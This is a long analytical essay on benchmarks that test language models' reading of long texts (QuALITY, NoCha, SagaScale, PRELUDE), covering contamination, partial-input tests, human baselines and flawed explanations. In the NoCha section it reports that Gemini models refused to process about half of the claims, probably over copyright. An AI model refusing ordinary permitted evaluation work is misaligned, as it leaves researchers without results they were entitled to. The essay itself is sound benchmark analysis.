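Pang and colleagues ran a partial-input test, giving models the question and options without the article. The best model scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on HARD questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding excerpts from the article raised that model's score by only 12 points overall and 8 on HARD questions.

The model had trained first on RACE and then on QuALITY. After training on RACE alone, it scored 36.5% on QuALITY without seeing the articles, so it had probably learned to recognize habits that many writers of multiple-choice questions share. Knowing what people usually do and feel would also help it guess answers.

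Giving the 2021 models more of the article did not help. Longformer, a model designed for long texts, could read up to 4,096 tokens but scored 39.5%, less than the best model given no article. Much of the original gap between models and people therefore arose because the models could barely use a long text, so the gap does not measure how badly they drew inferences from text they could use.

Later language models can read the whole article at once. Back and colleagues tested two small ones with and without the article, and Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did the same with two OpenAI models in *Synthetic continued pretraining*.

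| Model | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 32.0% |

The two pairs are not strictly comparable, because the OpenAI models tested without the article still had its title and author, along with five worked examples. All four models scored 28 to 47 points higher with the article, so by this measure QuALITY is a much better test of reading than it appeared to be in 2021. But GPT-4 still got about half of the questions right without the article.

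GPT-4's 51.3% could come from good guessing or from contamination. The Gutenberg stories were free online long before QuALITY existed, and the answers to QuALITY's training and development questions are public, though the test answers are not. Yang and colleagues concluded from the large gain that models did not know the articles well. Another of their results suggests that training on the articles alone would not help a small model much. After they trained Llama 3 8B further on the articles, it answered fewer questions correctly without seeing them than it had before. Its score rose from 39.5% to 56.2% only when they trained it on 455 million tokens of text GPT-4 had generated about the articles.

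Researchers still treat the articles as unfamiliar to models. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used QuALITY to represent knowledge that models had not seen in their initial training, and trivia questions to represent knowledge that they had. Further training raised scores by 8.9% on QuALITY and 3.2% on the trivia, which they took as a sign that the models already knew much of the trivia. But the models began the QuALITY experiment at an earlier stage of training, so they had more room to improve. Neither study checked whether the models' training data included QuALITY's questions and answers, which would contaminate the test more directly than the articles would.

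### Scores since 2021

*SAGE* (2025) lists RAPTOR with GPT-4 as the best system on the QuALITY leaderboard at the time. RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries of the article and searches it for material relevant to the question. With GPT-4, it scored 82.6% on the test questions and 76.2% on the HARD ones. It trailed people by 11 points overall and 13 on HARD questions, compared with 38 and 42 for the best models in the 2021 paper.

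The two RAPTOR scores imply that it got about 89% of EASY questions right, nearly 13 points above its score on HARD ones. For people without a time limit, the difference was 8 points. The HARD label is based on what hurried people failed to find, but those questions are also harder for a system with no time limit.

The most recent overall scores come from *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compared six ways of searching a long story and passing the results to a language model. The paper's own system, which builds a record of the story's characters, events and plot lines before searching, scored 86.2% on QuALITY with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The other five methods scored between 64.2% and 85.5% with the same model.

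These scores depend heavily on the search, since a single model's results varied by 22 points. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 86.1% in Yang and colleagues' test, where it had the entire article, so GPT-5.5 would probably score above 86.2% if it could also read the full text. Tian and colleagues used 2,523 questions, the same number as in QuALITY's training set. If these were the training questions, their answers had been public for years, and contamination could have raised the score.

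Tian and colleagues also counted how often at least one of five attempts was correct, which gave 92.3% for GPT-5.5. The human baseline of 93.5% was scored more strictly, because a panel gets a question right only if its majority answer is right, while the model can get credit for one lucky guess among four options. Comparing 86.2% with 93.5% is fairer, though it still sets the model's single answer against the combined answer of three people. Tian and colleagues did not report a separate score for HARD questions, where the gap had been widest.

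## NoCha: paired true and false claims about new novels

QuALITY's texts are a few thousand words long, and many had been free online for years before its questions were written. NoCha, short for "A Novel Challenge", uses whole novels, most of them too recent for models of the time to have seen much of them in training. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average about 98,600 words. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same point in the story. Models are scored on pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which they judge both claims correctly.

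### Claims written by readers

Reading a novel takes at least eight to ten hours, so paying people to do it is expensive. Karpinska and colleagues instead recruited 18 freelancers and 5 volunteers who had already read a novel published in 2023 or 2024. Three of the volunteers were researchers on the project. The writers earned $3 to $5 per pair of claims and could produce six to ten pairs an hour.

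A writer began with a true statement and then wrote a false version of it. The false claim had to be indisputably false but contain some truth, and writers could not simply swap one name for another. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model generated one claim and a reader wrote the other. Two of the researchers each spent about 160 hours reviewing every pair and discussing unclear cases with the writers.

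NoCha's website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a novel published in 2024. In the true claim, a character named Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key opens, despite her professional skills. In the false claim, she uses those skills and succeeds. The writer of the pair explains that Nusis cannot identify a portal because the object is really the cure for a poison. To judge both claims, a reader needs to know only that she failed, so the pair does not test whether the reader understood why. The true claim is also arguably false in part, because it mentions the portal that the key opens and the key does not open one. The models had instructions to answer "false" if any part of a statement was false.

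The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, so it cannot compare the two versions. Suppose it has no idea which claim is right and answers "true" with probability *q*. It will be right about the true claim with probability *q* and about the false claim with probability 1 − *q*, so on average

pair accuracy = *q* × (1 − *q*)

This is 25% if the model answers "true" half the time, and lower for any other value of *q*. A model that answers "true" 80% of the time would get 16% of pairs right, but still half of the single claims.

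### New books and private claims

Old novels are probably in the training data of most language models, along with summaries and reviews. Some benchmark designers try to hide a famous book by changing the names in it. GPT-4 Turbo recognised the originals and identified the changes when Karpinska and colleagues gave it excerpts from novels that another benchmark had altered this way.

Other designers rely on a closed-book test, a partial-input test in which the model answers without the book. If it does badly, they conclude that it has not memorised the text. Karpinska and colleagues object that a model that saw a novel in training may fail this test but still be helped by its memory of the novel when the text is in its prompt.

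They therefore used 63 novels from 2023 and 2024 and kept the claims about these novels private, to stop developers from training on the claims and because the books are under copyright. They published only the claims about four classics: *Little Women*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*.

The scores show little sign of contamination among the new books. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on novels from 2024 (53.5%) than on those from 2023 (56.7%), but four of the other five commercial models scored slightly higher on the newer ones. GPT-4o scored 73.3% on *The Great Gatsby*, which may reflect exposure to the book in training, but that score is based on only 15 pairs.

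Because the claims are private, outside researchers also cannot check them for errors or run the full test themselves. The protection weakens over time. Later models can train on the 2023 and 2024 novels and on what people have written about them, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new books.

### How the models did

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial models and five open-weight models. The table shows the commercial models and the best open-weight model, Command R, which did better with a simplified prompt.

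| Model | Pairs attempted | Pair accuracy | Pair accuracy on 354 shared pairs | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4% | 50.8% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 48.1% | 48.3% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2% | 40.1% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
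| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 34.2% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
| Command R | 445 | 22.5% | not applicable | 74.4% | 44.3% |

The models attempted different numbers of pairs because some novels were too long for some models' context windows. The two Gemini models could fit every book but refused to process about half of the claims, probably because of copyright. Only 354 pairs have answers from all six commercial models. These models rank in the same order on those pairs as on all the pairs they attempted, so the unequal subsets do not explain the ranking. But the shared pairs exclude the longest novels, so they can't be used to compare the models on those books.

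All five models with public weights had a pair accuracy below 25%, but they did not necessarily do worse than guessing on single claims. Gemma-10M, with the simplified prompt, was right about 77.5% of the true claims and 18.7% of the false ones. It apparently answered "true" to most claims regardless of their content, so its pair accuracy was only 7.5%.

If a model gives both claims in a pair the same label, it gets exactly one right. The published counts imply that GPT-4o did this in 258 of its 617 pairs, or 42%. It gave the claims different labels in the other 359 pairs, and both labels were correct in 344 of them. In nearly all the pairs it failed, GPT-4o therefore labeled two contradictory claims both true or both false. An ordinary true/false test would not have shown this, since GPT-4o got 76.7% of single claims right.

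Four of the commercial models were much better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. Some of their mistakes seem to come from rejecting anything the book does not say outright. One true claim about *How to Solve Your Own Murder* is that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared in 1966. For much of the novel, the father could be either of two men. Emily's baby was the mother of the main character, Annie, and near the end John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the text never explicitly names the father, although its explanation mentioned that he could be John.

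This inference is like working out where Ruth's brother was, but across a whole novel, and the model failed to make it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected another claim for calling a friendly ghost "benevolent", on the grounds that the book did not definitively establish this, though it recognized that the ghost seemed helpful. The instruction to reject any statement with a false part may have encouraged this strictness, so some of the failed pairs probably reflect a different standard of proof rather than a failure to follow the story.

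### Correct labels with wrong explanations

The prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning before answering. Three of the researchers checked the explanations that accompanied correct labels for seven books they had read. They found errors in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7% of GPT-4o's, 28.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, 45.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Each percentage is based on 41 to 77 explanations, so small differences between models mean little.

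One false claim about the mystery novel *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect* is that the book gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly labeled it false, citing a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon in the prologue. But that passage describes what mystery prologues usually contain, and the victim in this book is poisoned. The real hint is the narrator's early remark that the inspiration for the book would come from a drink with him.

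Errors like this matter because NoCha pairs claims to avoid rewarding models that are right for the wrong reason. Pairing makes lucky answers rarer, but a model can still reach the right label from irrelevant evidence. However, a model's written explanation is only weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

### How much of the book a claim needs

Four of the writers estimated how much text a reader would need to judge 121 pairs from eight books. Models did worse on pairs that needed more of it:

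| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Average pair accuracy of commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Several parts of the book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

The first row covers only 15 pairs, each rated by one person, so nobody knows whether other readers would have agreed. QuALITY's workers barely agreed when they made similar estimates. The ratings suggest that NoCha has far fewer lookup questions than earlier benchmarks. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) states that most NoCha claims require reasoning over the whole book, but the ratings don't support this, since the share in this sample was slightly under half.

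Another experiment raises doubts about what the last category means. Karpinska and colleagues used a standard keyword search to find the 50 excerpts from each book that best matched the claim, about 17% of the text on average, and gave GPT-4o only those. It scored 49.7% on all 1,001 pairs and 41.4% on the pairs that supposedly needed several parts of the book. The commercial models, given the whole book, averaged almost the same on those pairs. A claim can depend on scattered evidence without requiring an understanding of the whole novel, and a keyword search will sometimes find enough of that evidence.

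Length itself seems to make the task harder. Four of the books are collections of short pieces, so the researchers could test claims about one story by supplying either that story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, although the claims were the same and the extra text was irrelevant. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse, while the Gemini models held up fairly well. No model did very well even with a single story, so length is only part of the explanation.

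The commercial models' scores also varied with the book's setting, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Models may be able to fill gaps in a realistic story with what they know about the world, which would help less with a fantasy novel that has invented rules. The speculative books are also longer on average, and it may have been easier to write tricky claims about them.

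### Needles in haystacks

Before NoCha, researchers usually tested how well models use long texts with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester puts an unrelated sentence in a long document and asks a question that the sentence answers. By 2024, the best models were nearly perfect at this. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic test with documents of 128,000 tokens, and Command R scored 98.0%. On NoCha, GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2% and Command R scored at most 22.5%.

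The two tests differ in many ways, so this contrast doesn't show which difference matters. The needle is a single sentence that stands out from the text around it, and the question usually repeats some of its words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) kept the format of the needle test but removed most of the repeated words. By the paper's measurements, about 90% of a question's words also occur in the needle in the basic test, compared with about 7% in NoLiMa.

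In one of their needles, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The question is which character has been to Dresden, and answering it requires knowing that the opera house is there. In a harder version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which adds a second step. To separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the inference, Modarressi and colleagues first tested each model on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on these, so it evidently had the necessary knowledge. At 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of an average NoCha novel, it scored 69.7%. Ten of the twelve models fell to less than half of their short-text score at that length.

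Control tests on Llama 3.3 70B supported the idea that missing word matches caused much of the drop. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 56.2% on one-step questions and 25.9% on two-step questions. When the question named the opera house directly, it scored 98.5%. When the original questions came with four names to choose from, including the right one, its scores rose to 93.1% and 87.2%. Guessing alone would give only 25%. The model could apparently make the inference if a matching word led it to the right sentence.

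Modarressi and colleagues also inserted an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword. With that sentence added, GPT-4o lost more than 15% of its short-text score once texts exceeded about 1,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 without it. Jia and Liang had used much the same method to mislead SQuAD systems in 2017. Letting a model reason at length helped, but scores still fell on longer texts. On the ten hardest questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 99.9% with short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

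These experiments help show why checking claims about a novel is harder than a needle-in-a-haystack test. The sentence in which John calls himself Annie's grandfather may not mention Emily, her pregnancy or 1966, so a model that searches for the words of the claim could easily miss it.

### What people scored

For the human baseline, Karpinska and colleagues hired a second reader for each of six books to judge 152 claims in total. The second readers agreed with the writers' labels on 148 of them, or 97.4%. The paper reports this as human accuracy and contrasts it with GPT-4o's 55.8%, but the human score is for single claims, while GPT-4o's is for pairs. On single claims, GPT-4o scored 76.7%, about 21 points below the human score.

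A fair comparison on pairs requires an estimate. If a reader gets each claim right with probability 0.974 and the errors are independent, the chance of getting both right is

0.974 × 0.974 ≈ 0.949

or about 95%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone who misremembers an event may well misjudge both claims about it. If the four errors all fell in two pairs, readers would have got 74 of the 76 pairs right, which is 97.4% again.

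The paper reports its human results inconsistently. It gives agreement on 72 of 76 pairs, or 94.7%, but describes only two pairs with disagreements. It also gives the number of claims as 128 and, elsewhere, human accuracy as 96.9%, which would fit 124 correct answers out of 128. People's pair accuracy was therefore probably between 95% and 97%, around 40 points above GPT-4o's. With only 76 pairs, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 87% to 98%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but people clearly did better than GPT-4o.

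One of the two disagreements was the second reader's mistake. A couple in one novel had been together for three years but engaged for two, a detail the book mentions only once, and the reader confused the two. In the other, the writer of the claims had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film version. Counting that pair against the second reader slightly understated human accuracy. The researchers later rechecked all the claims about the classics.

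The baseline also comes from well-prepared readers. Five of the six had written claims for other books in the benchmark, so they knew how false claims might mislead them, as did the designers of DROP when they took their own test. They had also chosen to read the novels, and at least one had finished the book just before judging the claims. Someone who had read it a year earlier would probably do worse without looking things up.

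### Scores since 2024

The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to the project's web page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. They tested the new pairs only on models that had beaten chance on the original set and were the latest in their family. The leaderboard therefore combines scores from different sets of pairs and different numbers of attempted books.

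The most recent top score on the leaderboard is 67.4%, which Pham and colleagues reported for OpenAI's o1-preview in February 2025. That is almost 12 points above GPT-4o's original score and about 28 below the estimate for people. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so its score is not a guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Pham and colleagues also tried to improve small models by training them on similar claims. When Claude generated claims from a complete novel, only 26.9% of a sample were free of errors. They therefore had language models condense 479 out-of-copyright novels into chapter outlines and short summaries, and then generate claims from those. In a second sample, 83.3% of these claims were free of errors. The new claims cost about 5 cents each, compared with $1.70 for a claim written by a NoCha reader.

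Training Llama 3.1 8B on 16,000 of the generated claims raised its pair accuracy from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Pham and colleagues suggest that NoCha's claims often concern details that an outline leaves out. If so, scores on a benchmark made from outlines would overstate how well a model can check the details a reader of the full novel would ask about.

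Researchers outside the project can use only the four classics. *PonsRAG* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search a long story before answering. Its own system scored 72.2% on this public sample, and GPT-4o mini, with the text in its prompt, scored 60.3%. These scores count 126 claims individually, so guessing gives 50%, and they can't be compared with the leaderboard's pair accuracies. If errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, a score of 72.2% would mean getting both claims right in about 52% of pairs. GPT-4o mini was at a disadvantage because it could take in at most 128,000 tokens, and *Little Women* has about 235,000. The classics have been online for decades, so the sample lacks NoCha's main protection against contamination.

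### A closed-book filter in SagaScale

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, tried to reduce contamination without relying on new books or human writers. Their benchmark has 1,124 free-text questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, some of them well over 500,000 tokens long. They built it in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 generated questions and answers from sections of a novel's online encyclopedia article, such as the plot summary, together with related passages from the book.
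2. A model with web access checked each answer, and the researchers kept only those that it confirmed.
3. Software removed questions whose keywords returned very few search results for that novel, since few people would be likely to ask them.
4. Four strong models tried to answer the remaining questions without the book, and the researchers dropped every question that any of them got right.

The process began with 11,584 questions, and most of the cuts came in the last step. In a closed-book test on the finished set, no model scored above 11.7%. With the full text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the longest novels as on the shortest.

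The closed-book scores don't resolve the objection that Karpinska and colleagues raised, because many of the novels are old and widely discussed. Like DROP's filter, this one can favour questions with wrong gold answers. Du and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found errors in 5, so a perfect reader might score only about 95%. They tested twelve models but no human readers, so the size of any remaining gap between models and people is unknown.

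## PRELUDE: checking invented backstories against a whole novel

NoCha uses new novels to stop models from answering from memory, but that protection weakens as the novels age. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses older novels but tests models on events the novels never describe. Each item is a short invented backstory for one character, and the reader has to decide whether it is consistent with the novel or contradicts it. The backstories were created for the benchmark, so no model could have been trained on them before then.

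### Backstories from models, labels from readers

Yu and colleagues chose 13 novels, eight in Chinese and five in English, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. They had two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, outline backstories for about 40 characters, most of them in supporting roles. They gave the models the names of the character and the novel, but none of the novel's text, and instructed them not to contradict the original. Each bullet point in an outline became one item.

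Four people labelled the 795 items. Two were graduate students in literature or a related field and two were in computer science, and each worked on novels they had already read several times. Labelling an item took about ten minutes. Following a flowchart, the annotators first checked for three types of contradiction and, if they found none, chose between two types of consistency. Some of the examples below come from their guidelines and involve books outside the benchmark.

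| Label | Meaning | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, local | One detail in the novel conflicts with the backstory | Eustace Scrubb was born in London; the Narnia books give Cambridge | 94 |
| Contradiction, global (plot) | The backstory makes part of the plot or a character's motives unreasonable | Faria learned about poisons from an Indian medical text in Goa; he never shows such knowledge in *The Count of Monte Cristo* | 267, with the next row |
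| Contradiction, global (style) | The backstory clashes with the tone of the novel | A hermit taught the general Xiahou Yuan to march at magical speed; *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is largely realistic | |
| Consistent, core | The backstory fills a gap in the novel | Sirius Black annoyed his parents by mixing with non-magical people before he went to Hogwarts | 270 |
| Consistent, irrelevant | The backstory is a side story that conflicts with nothing | Faria entered the University of Bologna at 12 | 164 |

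A trial round exposed recurring problems, so Yu and colleagues added three rules. Annotators had to ignore adaptations and the historical figures the characters were based on. They had to assume that the novel begins right after the backstory, because some had explained away clear contradictions by imagining events in between. They also had to believe what characters said unless the novel later showed it to be a lie.

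Even with these rules, some judgements are delicate. The novel mentions neither Faria's studies in Goa nor his time in Bologna. The guidelines count the Goa claim as a contradiction because he never uses what he would have learned there, and the Bologna claim as consistent because he is a learned man.

After training, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

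kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

About 55% of the items are consistent and 45% contradictory, so two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. If the kappa of 0.78 refers to this two-way choice, the annotators agreed on about 89% of items.

Some of the disagreements were matters of judgement rather than slips. One backstory would make the Sweeper Monk, a martial artist in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, about 120 years old when he appears. The novel has other healthy fighters over 100, and the annotators could not settle whether 120 was too old. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) surveyed 78 benchmarks related to stories and found open data for 39. All but two of these accept only one right answer, although readers often interpret stories differently. *NARRABENCH* lists a character's motives among the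 matters with a range of acceptable answers. PRELUDE's plot contradictions can depend on motives, so some of its gold labels probably record one reasonable reading among several.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the backstories under instructions to stay consistent with the novel, so each of the 361 contradictions is a mistake that one of them made, which resembles adversarial collection. To check for a resulting bias, Yu and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on their own backstories. Without the novel, GPT-4o did slightly worse on its own (55.1%, compared with 58.8% on DeepSeek-R1's), but DeepSeek-R1 did better on its own (63.9%, compared with 56.2% on GPT-4o's). This is some reassurance that the models' individual quirks did not bias the test, but the check would not reveal mistakes that both models tend to make.

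### How much of the novel an item needs

An item about Faria, the priest whom the hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo* meets in prison, shows the kind of inference that Yu and colleagues wanted. A reader has to work out that the authorities arrested Faria while Napoleon was still emperor, and connect this with the Bourbon Restoration, when the French monarchy returned and replaced Napoleon. Neither fact contradicts the backstory until the reader works out what it implies. If a backstory had Faria jailed for plotting against Napoleon, for example, the reader would have to ask why the king who replaced Napoleon kept him locked up.

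Yu and colleagues state that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the novel. This matches the share of items labeled anything other than local contradiction (701 of 795), so the figure seems to come from the label definitions rather than from a count of the passages readers used.

Of those 701 items, 434 are consistent. Confirming that nothing in a novel conflicts with a backstory depends, in principle, on everything in the novel about the character. But this is a different task from combining scattered clues, and for the 164 irrelevant side stories there is little to find. The other 267 items, about a third of the benchmark, are global contradictions. Some of these don't require combining events either, since anyone who knows that *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is mostly realistic can reject a backstory that includes a magical march.

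### Five criteria and the case against NoCha

Yu and colleagues designed PRELUDE to meet five criteria, which they propose for any benchmark about long texts:

1. Memory of the text from training should not be enough to answer the questions.
2. The evidence should be scattered, so that finding one passage is not enough.
3. The questions should need several steps of inference, and splitting them into simple parts should not solve them.
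4. People should do much better than models.
5. Fine details should matter, so that a summary of the text is not enough.

To compare benchmarks, they turned each criterion into a number, using about 100 questions from each benchmark. For the first, they measured how much of the distance between guessing and human performance remains when GPT-4o answers without the book. GPT-4o scored 56% on PRELUDE, people scored 82% and guessing gives 50%, so the result is

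(82 − 56) ÷ (82 − 50) = 81%

The other measures follow a similar pattern, except the last, which is the relative change in GPT-4o's score when it is given excerpts instead of summaries of the same length.

| Criterion | NarrativeQA | NoCha, public claims | PRELUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond memory: distance to people that remains without the book | 49.3% | 35.8% | 81.3% |
| Scattered evidence: share of GPT-4o's lead over guessing that it loses with one excerpt instead of twenty | 10.6% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
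| Deep reasoning: share of a reasoning model's lead over guessing that a small model lacks | 52.1% | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| Model–human gap: distance to people that remains at GPT-4o's best | 49.3% | 35.8% | 65.6% |
| Beyond summaries: gain from excerpts over summaries | −11.8% | −7.5% | 3.4% |

NoCha is the benchmark closest to PRELUDE, but Yu and colleagues argue that its design has a weakness. Its claims summarise events or conclusions of the story, so they overlap with the book and with what people write about it. A model can therefore check a claim against a summary it memorised in training.

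GPT-4o scored 80.2% on NoCha's public claims without any book and at most 73.8% when given excerpts or summaries, so its memory was more useful than the search. But the public claims are about four famous classics, while the rest of NoCha uses new novels to limit answering from memory. The result supports the decision to use new novels but doesn't measure performance on the private claims. NoCha scored slightly higher than PRELUDE on scattered evidence.

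Several of the numbers are also unreliable, because dividing by a small lead magnifies small differences. On PRELUDE, the reasoning model scored 56% and the small model 52%, a difference of about four answers. Two more correct answers from the small model would have halved PRELUDE's score for deep reasoning, from 67% to 33%. Yu and colleagues concede that the measure means little if neither model clearly beats guessing, but say PRELUDE does not have this problem. With about 100 items, however, scores of 52% and 56% are too close to 50% to show that either model beats guessing.

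The memory and gap scores depend on using GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% on PRELUDE without the book. If it replaced GPT-4o in the calculation, the share of the distance that remains would fall from 81% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro might also do better on NoCha's classics, so PRELUDE could keep its lead, but it would no longer score high for resisting memory.

### People and models on the same 100 items

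For the human baseline, Yu and colleagues had three new readers, with backgrounds similar to the annotators', judge 100 items from novels they knew well. Systems answered the same items under several conditions, and most model scores below are averages over three attempts. Deep Research, an OpenAI service that searches the web and writes reports, was run only once.

| Reader | Source | Average F1 | Answer accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
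|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The novel | 81.7% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 64.3% | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0% | 65.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | None | 58.8% | 59.7% | not checked |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 60.7% | 66.3% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 59.1% | 66.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | Excerpts | 63.1% | 64.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Excerpts | 55.8% | 63.3% | not checked |
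| Deep Research | The web | 62.5% | 63% | 51% |

The F1 in this table is calculated from precision and recall on each of the two labels, not from shared words. Precision is how often a system is right when it uses a label, and recall is the share of the items with that label that it finds. The table gives the average of the two labels' F1 scores, so a system that overuses one label loses points.

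Yu and colleagues report that every system trails people by more than 15%. This is true of F1, where the best system is 16.7 points behind, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 13.3 points behind in accuracy. F1 is a reasonable choice here because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strong tendency to answer "contradictory". Without the book, its F1 was 76.8% on contradictions and 52.0% on consistent items. The published scores imply that more than half of the 100 items were contradictions, compared with 45% of the whole benchmark, so this tendency would have raised its accuracy.

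Careful readers could probably score higher than 82%. Yu and colleagues found that people's mistakes came mostly from overlooking information, because of tiredness or forgetting, and that discussion could resolve most disagreements. A few items would stay in dispute, such as the one about the Sweeper Monk's age. The 82% also has a wide margin of error, because it is based on three readers and 100 items.

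### What the models had to read

The models answered with no text, with excerpts or with access to the web, but none received a whole novel. The excerpts were the 40 passages most similar to the backstory, about 20,000 tokens, while the average novel in the benchmark has about 408,000. People had read the novels several times and could look for evidence in them, so the comparison is between readers who knew the whole story and models given at most about 5% of it.

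*Benchmarking Narrative Comprehension in Long-Context Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by Li, one of PRELUDE's designers, describes the task as judging a backstory "given the full text of a novel". The experiments never tested models with the full text, although this was possible for at least some models. In SagaScale, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro entire novels, including some longer than 500,000 tokens.

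Excerpts raised the F1 of five of the eight models on the full benchmark, by as much as 7.8 points. They lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models that had scored highest without the book. Yu and colleagues infer that better general reasoning does not necessarily bring better reasoning over long texts. They suggest that stronger models rely on knowledge from training and learn to ignore the text they receive.

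A poor choice of excerpts would also explain this pattern. The search retrieves passages that resemble the backstory, but the backstory describes events that the novel leaves out. The passage that contradicts it may be about something else, as in the item about Faria's arrest. The excerpts could then mislead a model that remembers the plot well more than they help it.

One item from *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* shows how this can happen. In the backstory, Murong Bo's dying mother gives him a jade pendant and urges him to restore the family's lost dynasty. This is consistent with the novel, in which his mother trains him harshly to become a king. A model that had judged the item correctly from memory rejected it when given excerpts. Its explanation was that the mission passed from father to son and that the mother's role had no basis in the text. Some models tested on NoCha had similarly rejected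 true claims that the novels never state outright.

Yu and colleagues also tried to teach models the task. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 695 items outside the human study, but its F1 on the other 100 fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.4% without the book and from 60.5% to 59.7% with excerpts. Putting many labelled examples in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's F1 from 65.0% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.3% to 59.5%. They argue that a little training can bring out an ability only if a model already has it, and conclude that current models are fundamentally limited in this type of reasoning.

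But training can also fail because labelled examples show models what the task is without giving them the facts about a character that decide an item, or because inconsistent gold labels make the examples harder to learn from. Testing the models with the complete novels would show more directly whether they lack the ability.

### Scores without the book

Several models scored well above chance when answering without the novel, which is a partial-input test. Yu and colleagues argue that new backstories weaken the memory shortcut "by construction". The new backstories do prevent a model from remembering the answer, but it can still remember the novel, and it may then reason much as the human readers did, from a story it already knows.

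Some evidence suggests that models use what they remember of the novels. PRELUDE's public subset draws on four classics, all written before 1900. Without the book, six of the eight models had a higher F1 on these items than on the full benchmark, by about 2 to 5 points. The two Gemini models did slightly worse on them, so the books' fame does not fully explain how models score without the text. Models might also recognise some backstories as implausible for any novel of that kind.

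A model that reasons from a remembered plot is doing something close to the intended task, while one that judges general plausibility is using a shortcut. Testing a model without the book on novels too recent for its training data could help show which it is doing. If it still scored well, memory could not be the reason.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Answer accuracy is the share of items that a system labels correctly. Reasoning accuracy is the share for which it also gives a valid justification. The two can differ widely when there are only two possible answers. If a system works out a share *s* of the items and guesses the rest, then on average

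answer accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

Gemini 2.5 Pro without the book had a reasoning accuracy of 43%. If it guessed on the other 57%, it would label about 71.5% of items correctly, close to the 68.7% it scored, so luck could account for nearly all of the gap between its reasoning and label accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and Deep Research did worse than this calculation predicts. Deep Research justified 51 of its answers and got 12 more labels right, when guessing would have added about 24. It was apparently misled on many of the items it could not solve.

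Yu and colleagues report that the models reached at most 47% reasoning accuracy, compared with 79% for people, a gap of more than 30 points. Deep Research trailed people by 28 points.

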